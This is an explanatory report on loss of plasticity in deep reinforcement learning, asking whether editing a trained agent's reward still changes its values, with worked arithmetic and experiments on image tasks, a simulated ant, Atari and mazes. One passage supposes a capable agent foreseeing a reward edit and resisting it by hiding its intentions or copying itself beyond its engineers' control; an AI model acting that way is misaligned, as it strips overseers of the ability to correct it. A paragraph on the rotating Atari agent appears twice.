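# Loss of plasticity in deep reinforcement learning, and whether a trained agent's values can be changed by changing its reward

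## How reward shapes an agent's values, and what loss of plasticity means

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a neural network's ability to learn from new data, caused by its earlier training. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) note in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* that reports of it in artificial networks go back more than two decades. It is a particular concern in deep reinforcement learning, where an agent made of deep neural networks learns by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward. As the agent's behaviour improves, its experience changes, and so do the quantities its networks have to predict. Researchers call this drift in data or targets non-stationarity.

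Suppose engineers train an agent for a long time, find that it favours the wrong outcomes, and edit the code that computes its reward. If the agent keeps its value estimates in a table, its values will change to match the new reward, given enough experience of it. If the agent is built from deep networks, whether its values change depends on the state of those networks. An agent capable enough to understand what the engineers are doing might also be able to influence whether its values change.

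### What an edit to the reward touches

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number computed by code called the reward function. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Its value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given state, action or plan, usually with later rewards counting for less. Some agents also learn a world-model, which predicts what will happen but not how good it would be. Many agents keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they continue to learn from.

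In this report, an agent's values are the learned dispositions that make it favour some outcomes and plans over others. An actor-critic agent has a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) that grades the policy's choices. Its values are largely whatever the value function rates highly.

Take a warehouse robot that earns +1 for every parcel that reaches a conveyor belt. It has learned to drop parcels from a height, because dropping is quick. The engineers notice the breakages and change the code so that a dropped parcel scores −1. The robot's world-model needs no correction, since parcels fall as they did before. What has to change is the value the robot puts on dropping them, and the edit does not touch that number. When the robot picks its next action it consults its policy or its value function. The reward function runs afterwards, and its output matters only because the learning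 algorithm uses it to adjust the weights, the numbers inside the networks that training changes. If the engineers have switched learning off, they can put anything they like in the reward function and the robot will go on dropping parcels. (An agent that learns a separate value estimate for each of several drives is a partial exception, since engineers can re-weight the drives and have the change act at once.)

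The reward function has a lot of influence over an agent that starts from nothing. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing them. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it gets better and better at winning. Swapping the two numbers, a tiny change in the code, makes it get better and better at losing instead. But in both cases the program learns from scratch, so we can't infer from this example what would happen if someone swapped the signs after it had already mastered winning.

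### The arithmetic of a changed reward

A common way to learn values is temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate using the estimate for the state that comes next. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, give the rule in its standard form:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here V(s) is the current value estimate for state s, r is the reward received on leaving it, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the current estimate and a new one based on r and V(s′). The step size α sets how much of that difference one update closes.

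Let s be the state in which the robot holds a parcel above the belt and is about to let go, and let V be its estimate of the value of s. The drop ends the episode, so the update rule reduces to V ← V + α(r − V). After long training V is +1, and the engineers then change the reward for the drop to −1. With α = 0.1, the first drop after the change moves V to 1 + 0.1 × (−1 − 1) = 0.8. Further drops take it to 0.62, 0.458, 0.312, 0.181 and 0.063, and the seventh takes it to −0.043. In general, V after n updates is −1 + 2(1 − α)ⁿ, which falls below zero once (1 − α)ⁿ is less than one half. With α = 0.001, that takes 693 updates. The slower learner is working correctly. Its designers may have chosen a small step to average out noise, but a small step also slows the change in V when the engineers change the reward.

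An agent that keeps a plain average of every reward it has received from an outcome changes even more slowly. If it has dropped 10,000 parcels at +1, it needs 10,001 drops at −1 before the average turns negative. Values also change more slowly in states further from the reward. Suppose another state comes before the drop, the approach to the belt, which gives no reward and also starts at a value of 1. Its estimate moves toward the estimate for the drop, which is still changing. With α = 0.1 and no discounting, the approach still has a value of 0.70 when the drop turns negative, and turns negative only on the 17th pass. A plan with many steps between decision and outcome has many such lags.

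The replay buffer can also keep the agent learning from the old reward, whatever the step size. Each stored item records a state, an action, the next state and the reward that the agent received at the time, so old drops are still stored with a reward of +1. If a share p of the drops that the agent samples carry the new score of −1, V settles near 1 − 2p. When p is 0.3, V settles near +0.4, and the robot still favours dropping parcels. The engineers can fix this by recomputing the stored rewards or emptying the buffer, but they have to remember to do it.

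In all these cases, the values in a table change. Each entry is a separate number, and with a constant step size every update closes the same fraction of the gap between the entry and its target, however old the entry is. A plain average also changes, but by smaller steps as the number of past rewards grows.

### Why a network may not move

A deep network computes the value of dropping the parcel from the observation, through layers of shared weights, instead of storing a separate entry for it. In the usual picture, as Klein and colleagues describe it, the layers before the last turn the state into a list of features, φ(s), and the last layer takes a weighted sum of those features, V(s) = ⟨φ(s), W⟩. An update changes each weight in proportion to the error and to how strongly that weight affects the output. If a unit has saturated, so that its output stays flat whatever its input, small changes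 to the weights feeding it don't affect the output, and those weights receive no correction however large the error. Because states share weights, an update that lowers the value of dropping a parcel may also change the value of picking one up.

So a network can be large enough to represent the right answer and still fail to learn it. *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a billion-parameter network that may have the capacity to represent a rich class of functions. If all its units have saturated, it cannot find those functions by gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error). The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to whether an old agent can adapt to a new reward.

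Lyle and colleagues also point to a source of non-stationarity that requires no outside change. The target in the temporal-difference rule, r + γV(s′), contains the network's own estimate, usually from a slightly older copy of its weights, so the targets shift as the network learns. By the time engineers edit the reward, a value network may already have been training on shifting targets since the start.

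### Defining and measuring plasticity

Plasticity is a network's ability to learn from new data within a given amount of training. The last clause matters, since almost any measurement stops after a set number of steps. Lyle and colleagues make the idea exact. Take a network with weights θ, draw a learning problem at random from some family of problems, run the optimiser for a fixed budget, and record the loss (the remaining error) at the end. Plasticity is a baseline b minus the average of that final loss:

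P(θ) = b − E[ loss after training from θ ]

The change in plasticity over a training run is P(θₜ) − P(θ₀), where θ₀ are the starting weights and θₜ those at time t. The term b cancels out, and a negative result means that the network has become worse at learning. Klein and colleagues define loss of plasticity as the trained network's error minus that of a freshly initialised network, when both are trained on the same final task with the same optimiser.

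Researchers measure plasticity in two ways. One is to train the network on a sequence of tasks and track how well it does on each new one. This takes little extra compute, since the training run also serves as the test, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues observe that the tasks must be equally difficult. Otherwise, a drop in performance may only mean that a task was harder than the ones before it. Some benchmarks make the tasks equally difficult by having the network learn arbitrary labels for a set of images, then shuffling the labels and training it again.

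The alternative is a held-out probe, in which the experimenter pauses training, copies the network, trains the copy on a task outside the main sequence, and then discards it. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cycle their language models through eight languages, from English to Russian, and after every cycle train a copy on five billion tokens (word fragments) of Vietnamese. They score the area under the loss curve, which reflects how early the model learns as well as its final loss. Because they discard the updates, the main model never learns any Vietnamese, so the probe is equally new to it each time.

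Lyle and colleagues devised a more abstract probe for reinforcement learning agents, in which a copy of the agent's network has two thousand optimiser steps to fit a new set of targets. The inputs come from the agent's replay buffer. To make the targets, they multiply the output of a second, randomly initialised network by 100,000 and take the sine, which gives something close to noise. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) instead set each target to the network's own current prediction plus the sine of a random angle. The squared sine of a random angle averages one half, so the initial loss is nearly the same however long the network has been trained. They then report the fraction of that loss the copy removes, so a copy that reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0.1 scores 0.8.

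Such probes only roughly indicate how well a network can adapt to a changed reward. They test whether it can move its predictions in arbitrary directions, while a changed reward requires one particular movement, which may be easier or harder. Reversing the sign of every reward is an easy case in theory. For a fixed policy it reverses the sign of every value, and the network could match this by flipping the signs of its last layer's weights and leaving the rest unchanged. But if the new reward penalizes drops only when the parcel is fragile, and the old reward never required the network to distinguish fragile parcels from sturdy ones, the network has to learn a new feature. A low probe score is more worrying in that case.

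How far these results carry over also depends on what the tests measure and how abruptly their tasks change. A network may still be able to fit new training data (trainability) while doing worse on fresh examples of the same task (generalizability), and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) treats these as separate aspects of plasticity. Across four benchmarks covering both, it also found that the loss depends heavily on how abruptly the task changes, and that networks stay plastic for longer when the change is gradual. Most benchmarks switch tasks abruptly, and an edit to a reward function is also an abrupt change unless the engineers phase it in.

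### Forgetting, exploration and instability

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones. Loss of plasticity is the opposite problem, in which a network keeps what it has learned but learns little more. Engineers who change the robot's reward want it to forget its old valuation of dropped parcels, which loss of plasticity can hinder, but still remember how to drive.

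Poor exploration can look like loss of plasticity because the agent's behaviour stays the same in both cases. An agent that never tries an action gets no data about it, so even a perfectly plastic network cannot learn that the action's reward has changed. This was not a problem in the robot example, because the robot had learned to drop parcels and so kept doing it and receiving the new penalty. If the edit were reversed, so that an action which used to score −1 now scored +1, the robot would avoid the action it needed to try to correct its estimate. Lyle and colleagues can study plasticity separately from exploration because a value network's targets shift even when the policy and the inputs stay fixed.

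Value learning can also become unstable, with estimates building on one another until they grow absurdly large. To distinguish this instability from gradual loss of plasticity, Bordne and Biedenkapp tracked the largest value estimates alongside their probe. In their hardest noisy control tasks, instability did more damage. They also cite earlier work suggesting that in soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for continuous control, the critic's plasticity matters more than the actor's. The critic holds most of what this account calls values.

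### Brain-like AGI

Some of the argument about editing rewards concerns brain-like AGI, Byrnes's term for a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns by the same principles as the human brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a learning subsystem that starts with random weights and learns over a lifetime, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem that sets the reward signals shaping that learning. Byrnes locates the steering subsystem around the hypothalamus and brainstem, and holds that all human desires, including compassion and justice, derive directly or indirectly from its reward function. In *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety* (2026), Byrnes infers that the source code of a brain-like AGI will contain a "reward function slot", which its programmers can fill as they please. Byrnes grants that the neuroscience is controversial, and many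 evolutionary psychologists reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) classes the design as a form of actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning, with more in common with MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, than with a language model.

A slot gives engineers somewhere to make the edit. Whether the edit then changes a mature agent's values depends on its learning algorithm, and Byrnes assumes a good deal of plasticity. Brain-like AGI would keep learning after its release into the real world, and Byrnes suggests, as a starting point, mostly forgetting about its "childhood environment", because the agent will settle into whatever suits its reward function and present surroundings. That would make a later edit to the reward more likely to work, provided the agent keeps learning freely. In a network that loses plasticity with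 age, the childhood environment would matter much more.

### Four ways a reward change can fail

The network may be unable to fit the new signal, which is the most severe form of loss of plasticity. The robot drops a parcel and receives a reward of −1, but the network's estimate stays where it was or settles at the wrong number, however long training continues.

Slowness is a matter of degree, and it can come from a small step size, a long chain of states, or a network that still learns but needs many times as much data as a new one. The engineers may eventually get the values they want, but the robot breaks parcels in the meantime. A test with a fixed budget cannot distinguish slow learning from an inability to learn, since a network that fails a test of two thousand steps might pass one of two hundred thousand.

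An agent may also keep its old values because it never learns from the new reward. It may avoid the situations where the reward has changed, its replay buffer may be full of old rewards, or learning may still be turned off. Restoring the network's plasticity would not help in these cases. The agent needs to be trained on data that includes the new reward.

Lastly, the agent may prevent the change. To do this, it needs a world-model that includes the engineers and their habits, which the parcel robot lacks. Byrnes describes the field's normal practice as a loop in which engineers train an agent, see what it does, and, if it does the wrong thing, turn it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes expects the loop to work for some time yet, then break down once agents plan well enough to foresee an edit and work around it. Such an agent might hide its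 intentions or copy itself to a computer that the engineers do not control. If it succeeded, the new reward would never reach its network, even if the network were as plastic as when training began.

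## Experiments that train one network for a long time

If long training leaves a network unable or slow to fit a new reward, it should also make the network worse at learning other new things. Researchers have tested this by training one network on a long series of tasks. These experiments change the images, the friction of a floor or the whole game, and none changes only the reward. They can therefore only show whether a network still learns new material after long training, which it would have to do for an edited reward to work.

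### Thousands of image tasks

The results are easiest to interpret in supervised learning, where the network has no influence over what data it sees next. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of small tasks. In each task, the network had to tell apart two classes of image drawn at random from a set of 1,000. Later pairs were no harder on average than earlier ones, which a fair test requires.

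For each task, the network trained on 1,200 small images, 600 from each class, and then labelled 200 images it had not seen. It went through the training images 250 times in batches of 100, or 3,000 weight updates per task and 6 million over 2,000 tasks. The experimenters reset the weights into the two output units to zero at every task switch. They concede that this is not ideal, because it gives the network information about when the task changes. If anything, the reset should have made later tasks easier.

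Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The linear network cannot get worse over the series, because resetting its output weights resets the whole network. Dohare and colleagues ran each setting 30 times. With the largest of the three step sizes they plotted, the deep network did best on the first two tasks but ended below the linear network. With smaller steps, it improved for a while, then declined and ended slightly above the linear network. One of the researchers independently reproduced the experiment to make sure that a bug had not caused the drop.

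The old network could still learn. After 3,000 updates on a pair of classes it had never had to separate, its accuracy was well above the 50% that guessing would give. But it had lost roughly the benefit of having hidden layers. If a value network deteriorated in the same way, engineers might still be able to teach it that dropping parcels is bad, but fail to teach it a subtler rule.

The group's later paper in Nature, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), adds an experiment with CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. An 18-layer network first learned five classes, then ten, then fifteen, and so on, always training on all the classes introduced so far. Because the problem gets harder as classes are added, the group compared this network with a new one trained from scratch on the same classes. The incrementally trained network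 did better up to about 40 classes, then fell behind, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower. Dohare and colleagues conclude that loss of plasticity is often severe over many tasks but may not occur at all over a few.

This makes it hard to say what the image experiments imply for a single edit to a reward function. If everything an agent learned before the edit counts as one task, the edit starts only the second, and the early part of the CIFAR-100 result suggests that the earlier learning would help. But a value network's targets shift throughout its training, so it's unclear how many "tasks" a mature one has already been through, and the image experiments can't settle that.

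Dohare and colleagues also tested whether the effect depended on details of the set-up. They used MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and made each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way. The network saw each image once and got no signal when the task changed, which removes the concern about resetting the output weights. Over 800 shuffles, its accuracy rose at first and then fell steadily. In a shorter test of 150 tasks, they varied the width of the layers from 100 to 10,000 units. The narrow networks showed the most loss, but even the widest showed some. Accuracy also fell from task to task when the shuffle changed only once every million images, over 48 tasks in all.

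They even found loss of plasticity in a toy problem whose inputs changed one bit at a time, with all six activation functions they tried. The network had only five hidden units, so the result is weak evidence about large ones. These results are compatible with the 2026 work on gradually changing tasks if gradual change delays the loss but doesn't always prevent it.

### A walking robot that stops walking

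For reinforcement learning, Dohare and colleagues trained an agent to control a simulated ant-shaped robot with eight joints. The agent earned reward mainly for moving forward, and lost some for large actions and for hard contact with its surroundings. They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm common in robotics. PPO trains on experience from the agent's current policy and then discards that experience, so it keeps no large store of old rewards. The policy and the value function were separate networks, each with two hidden layers of 256 units.

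In one version of the task, the experimenters changed the friction between the ant's feet and the floor every 2 million steps, drawing the new coefficient from a range of 0.02 to 2.00. To move fast, the ant had to relearn how to walk each time. Across 100 runs, standard PPO did well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Different optimiser settings made the decline less severe but did not prevent it. Agents with added remedies, such as continual backpropagation, dipped at each change and then recovered, so the task remained learnable.

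Then they held the friction constant for 50 million steps. The average reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode. This result is more troubling than the first because neither the ant's environment nor its reward function had changed. The experiment was unusual only in its length. Researchers typically stop such runs at 3 million steps, about when the decline began. Two other simulated robots, a hopper and a walker, also got much worse in runs of up to 100 million steps.

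Loss of plasticity is only part of the explanation. Dohare and colleagues point out that the ant had once known a good way to walk, so the drop in reward means that it forgot, and its failure to recover means that it could no longer relearn. Engineers who edited its reward at step 20 million to change its values would have had a robot that could not walk under either reward, rather than one that still pursued what its first reward function had taught it to pursue.

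Not every kind of agent may fail like this. Dohare and colleagues expect loss of plasticity to matter most for systems with a small replay buffer or none, because a large buffer can hide the effect of new data.

### Atari games in rotation

A year earlier, however, a group based largely at DeepMind had found a similar decline in an agent that did have a large buffer. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained Rainbow, an agent that learns a value function and uses it to pick actions, on a repeating sequence of Atari video games. Rainbow was highly tuned for these games but usually learns them one at a time. Here it played each game for 20 million frames before moving to the next. The experimenters did not reset its weights or replay buffer when the game changed. Some experiments ran for 50 days and covered 2 billion interactions.

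Rainbow did fairly well on its first visit to a game. In most games it then learned more slowly on each later visit and typically ended with a lower score, until in some cases it didn't improve at all. Old data cannot easily explain this, because the replay buffer held only a million frames, a twentieth of a visit, so it contained nothing from the old game after the first million frames of a new one. The pattern also appeared with ten games in the cycle instead of five, and in DQN, the simpler agent from which Rainbow descends. The decline was smaller when visits were shortened to 10 million frames. With visits of 50 million frames, Rainbow saw each game only twice and still did worse the second time.

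These long runs provide limited evidence. Each curve averages only five runs because each run took so long. Abbas and colleagues call the results "demonstrative" and say that their experiments cannot show that such failures will always occur. Their plots also compare Rainbow with a "reset agent" that starts afresh at every switch, but they did not run this agent. Instead, they took the learning curve of a new Rainbow on its first visit to each game and repeated it for every later visit. This is reasonable as an expected value, since an agent that starts from nothing should do equally well each time on average. But the repeated curve shows none of the variation that real restarts would have had, and any luck in the first visits is repeated in all the later ones.

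Swapping one Atari game for another changes the screen, the rules and the size of the rewards all at once. Abbas and colleagues also tried a milder change, rotating Rainbow through different modes of the same game, and the loss of plasticity mostly disappeared. Of three games, only Breakout showed it clearly, and its worst modes were largely those that let the player catch the ball, or steer it after it left the paddle. In Freeway, the agent recovered faster on each return to a mode and beat its earlier scores. In Space Invaders, it held up in every mode but one.

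Editing the reward function is in one respect even milder than changing a game's mode, because it leaves the screen and the rules unchanged. The results for Freeway and Space Invaders are therefore somewhat encouraging for retraining an old agent. But three games are a small sample, and Abbas and colleagues could not predict which changes would be hard. A reward edit can also reverse the value of an outcome, which changes of mode mostly don't do.

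Abbas and colleagues then compared how the rotating agent's weights changed on one game, Alien, with the changes in another Rainbow agent that played only Alien for the same number of frames. For each visit, they measured how far the weights had moved by the halfway point, as a share of the movement in the first visit. By the tenth visit, this share was 75% for the agent that played only Alien and 20% for the rotating agent.

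Small weight changes can be harmless, because an agent that has mastered a game has little left to correct, and the uninterrupted agent's loss was indeed falling. The rotating agent's loss had grown large, so it had plenty to correct, but most of its gradients, which determine the direction each weight moves, had shrunk almost to zero. Only a tiny share of units in the hidden layers that computed its value estimates still gave any output, and a unit with no output blocks corrections just as a saturated one does.

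This closely resembles the failure described earlier, in which a network has a large error but hardly changes. Even so, the rotating agent had not kept its old values. Each time it returned to a game, it had forgotten how to play and had to start again. The ant also forgot what it had learned and had to start again.

Even so, the agent that rotated between games did not keep its old values. Each time it returned to a game, it had forgotten how to play and had to start over, as the ant did.

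### Too much training too early

In both of these experiments, the damage built up over many millions of steps. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues had already shown in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that it can happen near the start of training. They used soft actor-critic to teach a simulated four-legged robot to run. The agent normally makes one update per step. In their "heavy priming" experiment, it collected 100 data points and made 100,000 updates on them before normal training resumed. It still had not recovered after almost a million new steps.

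Nikishin and colleagues acknowledge that no practical system would train so heavily on so little data. But a replay buffer also makes ordinary agents train more on early experience than on later experience, though to a lesser degree. If an agent keeps all its experience and draws one stored item at random per step, then by step T it will have drawn the item from step k about ln(T/k) times on average. After a million steps, it will have drawn the item from step 1,000 about 6.9 times and the item from step 900,000 about 0.1 times, a ratio of roughly 66 to 1. Making more updates per step multiplies both counts. Designers do this to learn more from each piece of experience, but it also lets the agent overfit its earliest data before it has collected much else.

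In a follow-up experiment, Nikishin and colleagues trained an agent with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to a newly initialized copy of the same agent, which learned quickly and approached the best performance on the task. So the failing agent had collected data good enough to learn from, and the problem was in its networks.

*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) examined the early phase of training and traced much of this trouble to value divergence, the runaway instability in value estimates described earlier. With a simple normalization that kept the network's internal signals at a fixed scale, agents could make many updates per step and go on learning without resets. They performed well even on the notoriously difficult tasks of controlling a simulated dog. So the trouble may not mean, as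 it first appears to, that an agent's first lessons can fix its outlook for good. That would make its values hard to change late, contrary to the suggestion that a brain-like AGI would mostly outgrow its childhood environment.

Shared weights are enough to make a network's value estimates grow out of control. Suppose an update that raises the estimated value of one state by 1 also raises that of the next state by 1.05. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the first state rises by about 1.04, which is more than its estimate rose. The error grows by about 4% a round, and after 500 rounds it is more than a hundred million times its original size. Real rewards would normally bring the estimates back down, but early in training the agent has tried few actions, and it has no data to correct estimates that are far too high for the others.

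If this is what heavy priming does, the primed robot fails because its value estimates no longer predict future reward, not because it has become attached to its first hundred experiences. A reward change might still fail for this reason, but engineers can detect the fault by checking how large the value estimates are, and they may be able to prevent it.

The most recent evidence supports Hussing and colleagues' account for one hard task and complicates it for others. Bordne and Biedenkapp trained soft actor-critic agents for a million steps to control a simulated walker, quadruped and humanoid, while adding random noise to the agents' observations or actions. In principle, noise that averages to zero should only slow an agent's learning. But if the agent gives too much weight to its early samples, their noise may never average out.

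Bordne and Biedenkapp found with their probe that noisy observations tended to lower the plasticity of the quadruped's critics. In most of the quadruped runs that never beat a random agent, the critics had lost nearly all their plasticity. The link was weaker for the humanoid, where agents often failed after losing only a little plasticity. The pattern was reversed for the walker, the easiest of the three. Its critics were more plastic on average when the observations were noisy, and its scores were slightly lower in runs with higher plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp suspect that a little noise stops an agent from settling too soon on a simple way of moving.

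The result most relevant to old agents is that critics lost most of their plasticity very early in training on the two hard tasks with the noisiest observations. In the quadruped, the value estimates also diverged dramatically and training did not recover, but in the humanoid they did not diverge. Bordne and Biedenkapp describe instability as catastrophic wherever it occurs, whereas loss of plasticity and overfitting to early samples tend to cause gradual declines. With five runs per setting and noise of the same strength on every part of the observation, the experiments separate these two patterns only roughly. Still, plasticity does not depend simply on an agent's age. The ant's problems began after 3 million steps, while these critics had problems well before their first million. An engineer who wants to know whether an agent can still learn a new reward will learn more by testing its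 critic than by asking how long it has trained.

### New mazes, same rules

Most of the early work on plasticity in reinforcement learning used agents with replay buffers. The ant experiment was an exception, but it covered only one kind of task, and Juliani and Ash (2024) called it "somewhat ad hoc" in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They set out to test PPO more systematically. Their main environment is a small maze in which the agent has 100 moves to collect blue jewels, worth +1 each, and avoid red ones, worth −1. Training consisted of ten rounds of 100 mazes each.

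Between rounds they either scrambled the pixels of the agent's view, replaced all the mazes with new ones, or added new mazes to the old. At the end of each round they compared the agent's average reward with that of an agent whose weights they had completely reset before the round.

When they scrambled the view, the agent that kept its weights fell behind the one that started over. The same thing happened when they replaced the mazes. This is more surprising, because the new mazes came from the same generator as the old ones, with the same walls, jewels and rewards in different places. Experience of the first hundred mazes should have helped with the next hundred. When they added mazes to the old set, experience helped somewhat with the training mazes, but the agent did worse than a reset one on mazes it had never seen. The problem also appeared in harder settings, including CoinRun, a platform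 game with computer-generated levels, and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

So the change does not have to be drastic to do harm. This is hard to reconcile with the Freeway and Space Invaders results, where Rainbow coped with new modes that altered the game itself. The experiments used different algorithms, network sizes and amounts of training, and no experiment has yet varied these one at a time to explain the difference in results.

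In Juliani and Ash's maze experiments, agents with larger weights and more dead units (units that never give any output) tended to lose more reward. Neither the size of the gradients nor how far the weights moved at each update had a significant linear relationship with the lost reward. When Juliani and Ash put all their measures into one statistical model, weight size and gradient size both helped predict reward on the training mazes, but the number of dead units no longer did. The shrinking weight changes that Abbas and colleagues found in Alien were therefore a sign of trouble in that agent, but they aren't a reliable sign in general.

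The reward for each jewel never changed in these mazes, so no agent had to learn that red was now good and blue bad. Such a swap would have been the simplest test of a reward change.

### Lost plasticity or lost exploration

A reinforcement learning agent gets only the data that its own behaviour produces, whereas an image classifier gets the same images however it performs. When an agent's score stops rising, the cause could therefore be lost plasticity or poor exploration. Dohare and colleagues say that evidence of this sort, including their own experiment with a simulated ant, cannot be as definitive as the evidence from images.

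One way around the problem is to remove the agent's choices from the experiment. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023) first trained an agent on the Atari game Up'n Down for 200 million frames and saved its policy every 10 million. For each saved policy, they collected game states and calculated the reward the policy actually earned from each state onward. This gave them a series of ordinary prediction problems, in which the network had to predict the value function of each successive policy. They then trained one network on the problems in order, with 1,000 iterations for each.

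A network that was reset before every problem fitted each one. A network that kept its weights took longer and longer to reduce its error, even though the problems were closely related and practice on one might have been expected to help with the next. The data were fixed in advance, so no exploration was involved. Of the experiments on long training described so far, this one is closest to editing a reward, after which a trained value network would have to learn new values for a familiar game. The slowdown is the milder form of failure, though 1,000 iterations are too few to tell whether the network would eventually have fitted every problem.

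Nikishin and colleagues used plasticity injection to separate the two possible causes in agents that choose their own data. This method gives a network fresh trainable weights without changing its current predictions. The agent's behavior is the same immediately after the change, so if it later improves, the most likely explanation is that its old weights were limiting its learning. They tested the method on agents trained on 57 Atari games, with three runs per game. The results varied between games, as four examples show.

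In Phoenix, the score had stalled, and the injection doubled the final score. In Space Invaders, the agent was still improving, but the injection made it improve faster toward the end, which suggests that it had begun to lose plasticity at around 100 million frames. In Assault, the score had also stalled, but the injection made no difference. The game enters a new phase at a score of about 2,800, where the player needs an action that was of no use before, and the agent was not discovering it. The scores alone would not have distinguished this problem from the one in Phoenix. In Robotank, the agent was learning normally, and the injection did not help. Nikishin and colleagues call lost plasticity their "best interpretation" of the improvements, since plasticity is hard to measure directly.

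The ant's collapse has recently come under the same suspicion. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied PPO agents that choose actions in the usual way for robots. The network computes a preferred action, and the agent draws its actual action from a bell curve around it, with standard deviation σ. A large σ makes behaviour more varied. During training, σ tends to shrink, sometimes prematurely, and the agent does nearly the same thing every time.

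Grieco and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak conditions, a shrinking σ causes several of the signs that other researchers had interpreted as loss of plasticity. The agent draws its action a from a bell curve centered on its preferred action μ, so the slope of the log-probability of a with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ². A typical a lies about one σ away from μ, which makes the slope typically about 1/σ. As σ goes to zero, the slope grows without limit, and the network's gradients grow with it. The curvature of the objective that PPO maximizes grows faster still, like 1/σ².

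High curvature makes training unstable because an update of a given size overshoots. In plain gradient training, the largest safe step size is 2 divided by the curvature. If σ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the gradients become about 10 times as large and the curvature about 100 times as large, so a step size that was a tenth of the limit is now ten times the limit. PPO normally uses an optimiser that rescales its steps, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The instability could therefore wreck the networks of an ant that had settled into one way of walking, even if its surroundings stayed the same.

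Grieco and colleagues tested the theory on an established benchmark and a real robot arm. They report that σ had a significant effect on how much plasticity agents appeared to lose, and that several known remedies work by indirectly influencing σ. If they are right, some of the apparent loss of plasticity in PPO began as a failure to explore. Their argument covers only agents that draw actions from a bell curve, so it does not apply to the ImageNet classifier or the Up'n Down value network, which take no actions, or to Rainbow, which picks from a short list of joystick moves.

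For an agent of the kind they studied, a small σ would also hinder a reward change more directly. Suppose engineers change the reward so that the best action is 0.5 away from the one the agent prefers. With σ at 0.5, the agent tries actions at least that far away in the right direction about one time in six. With σ at 0.05, the best action is ten standard deviations away, and the agent will practically never try it. The engineers could raise σ first, and earlier work that Grieco and colleagues cite found that agents adapt better to changing tasks when training encourages varied actions more strongly.

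## What changes inside a network that stops learning

By the time a network stops learning, the values of its weights have changed, and sometimes so have the running averages that the optimiser keeps. The number of weights is the same, and usually so is the training algorithm. Researchers have proposed several ways in which the changes could slow or stop learning. The cause matters when engineers change an agent's reward, because they can wait for a slow network but have to repair one that cannot learn at all. Much of the evidence comes from a Google DeepMind group around Clare Lyle, whose papers from 2023 to 2025 partly revise one another.

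### Units that never switch on

Many of the networks in these experiments use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Such a unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum on if it is positive. Otherwise it outputs zero. Suppose one unit in the parcel robot's value network has a single input x, the height of the gripper, which runs from 0 to 1. The unit computes h = max(0, wx + b), and the next layer multiplies h by a weight v. Let δ be the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output, which is large when the value estimate is far off. The gradients for the two weights are then:

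∂L/∂v = δ · h

∂L/∂w = δ · v · x if wx + b > 0, and 0 otherwise

With w = 2 and b = −1, the unit is active whenever the gripper is above 0.5, and training can then adjust both w and b. If one large update pushes b down to −3, wx + b is at most −1, so h and the gradients for w and b are zero at every height, however wrong the estimate is. The unit is then dead, and will stay dead unless its inputs change, which can happen if layers below it are still learning.

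To count units that are nearly inactive as well as dead ones, researchers compare each unit with the others in its layer. Klein and colleagues give the usual formula, where E is an average over inputs and H is the number of units in the layer:

sᵢ = E|hᵢ(x)| ÷ [ (1/H) Σₖ E|hₖ(x)| ]

A unit is dormant if its score sᵢ is at or below a chosen threshold. If four units have average outputs of 2, 1, 0.98 and 0.02, the layer's mean is 1, and a threshold of 0.05 marks only the last as dormant. That unit may still learn a little, and the formula misses some units that can't learn. For example, a tanh unit stuck near 1, where its output levels off, gets a high score even though almost no gradient passes through it.

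Many units can die just after the targets change. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a small network until it had memorised random labels for MNIST digits, then shuffled the labels and kept training. At first the network mostly unlearned the old labels, quickly losing confidence in them, and the updates to a first-layer unit tended to push its summed input in the same direction for every image. A unit ends up dead if this sum falls on every image. If the sum rises on every image, the unit is always on, so it passes gradients but acts as a linear function, and a network with too many of these "zombie" units can represent less. Some units recovered once the network began to fit the new labels.

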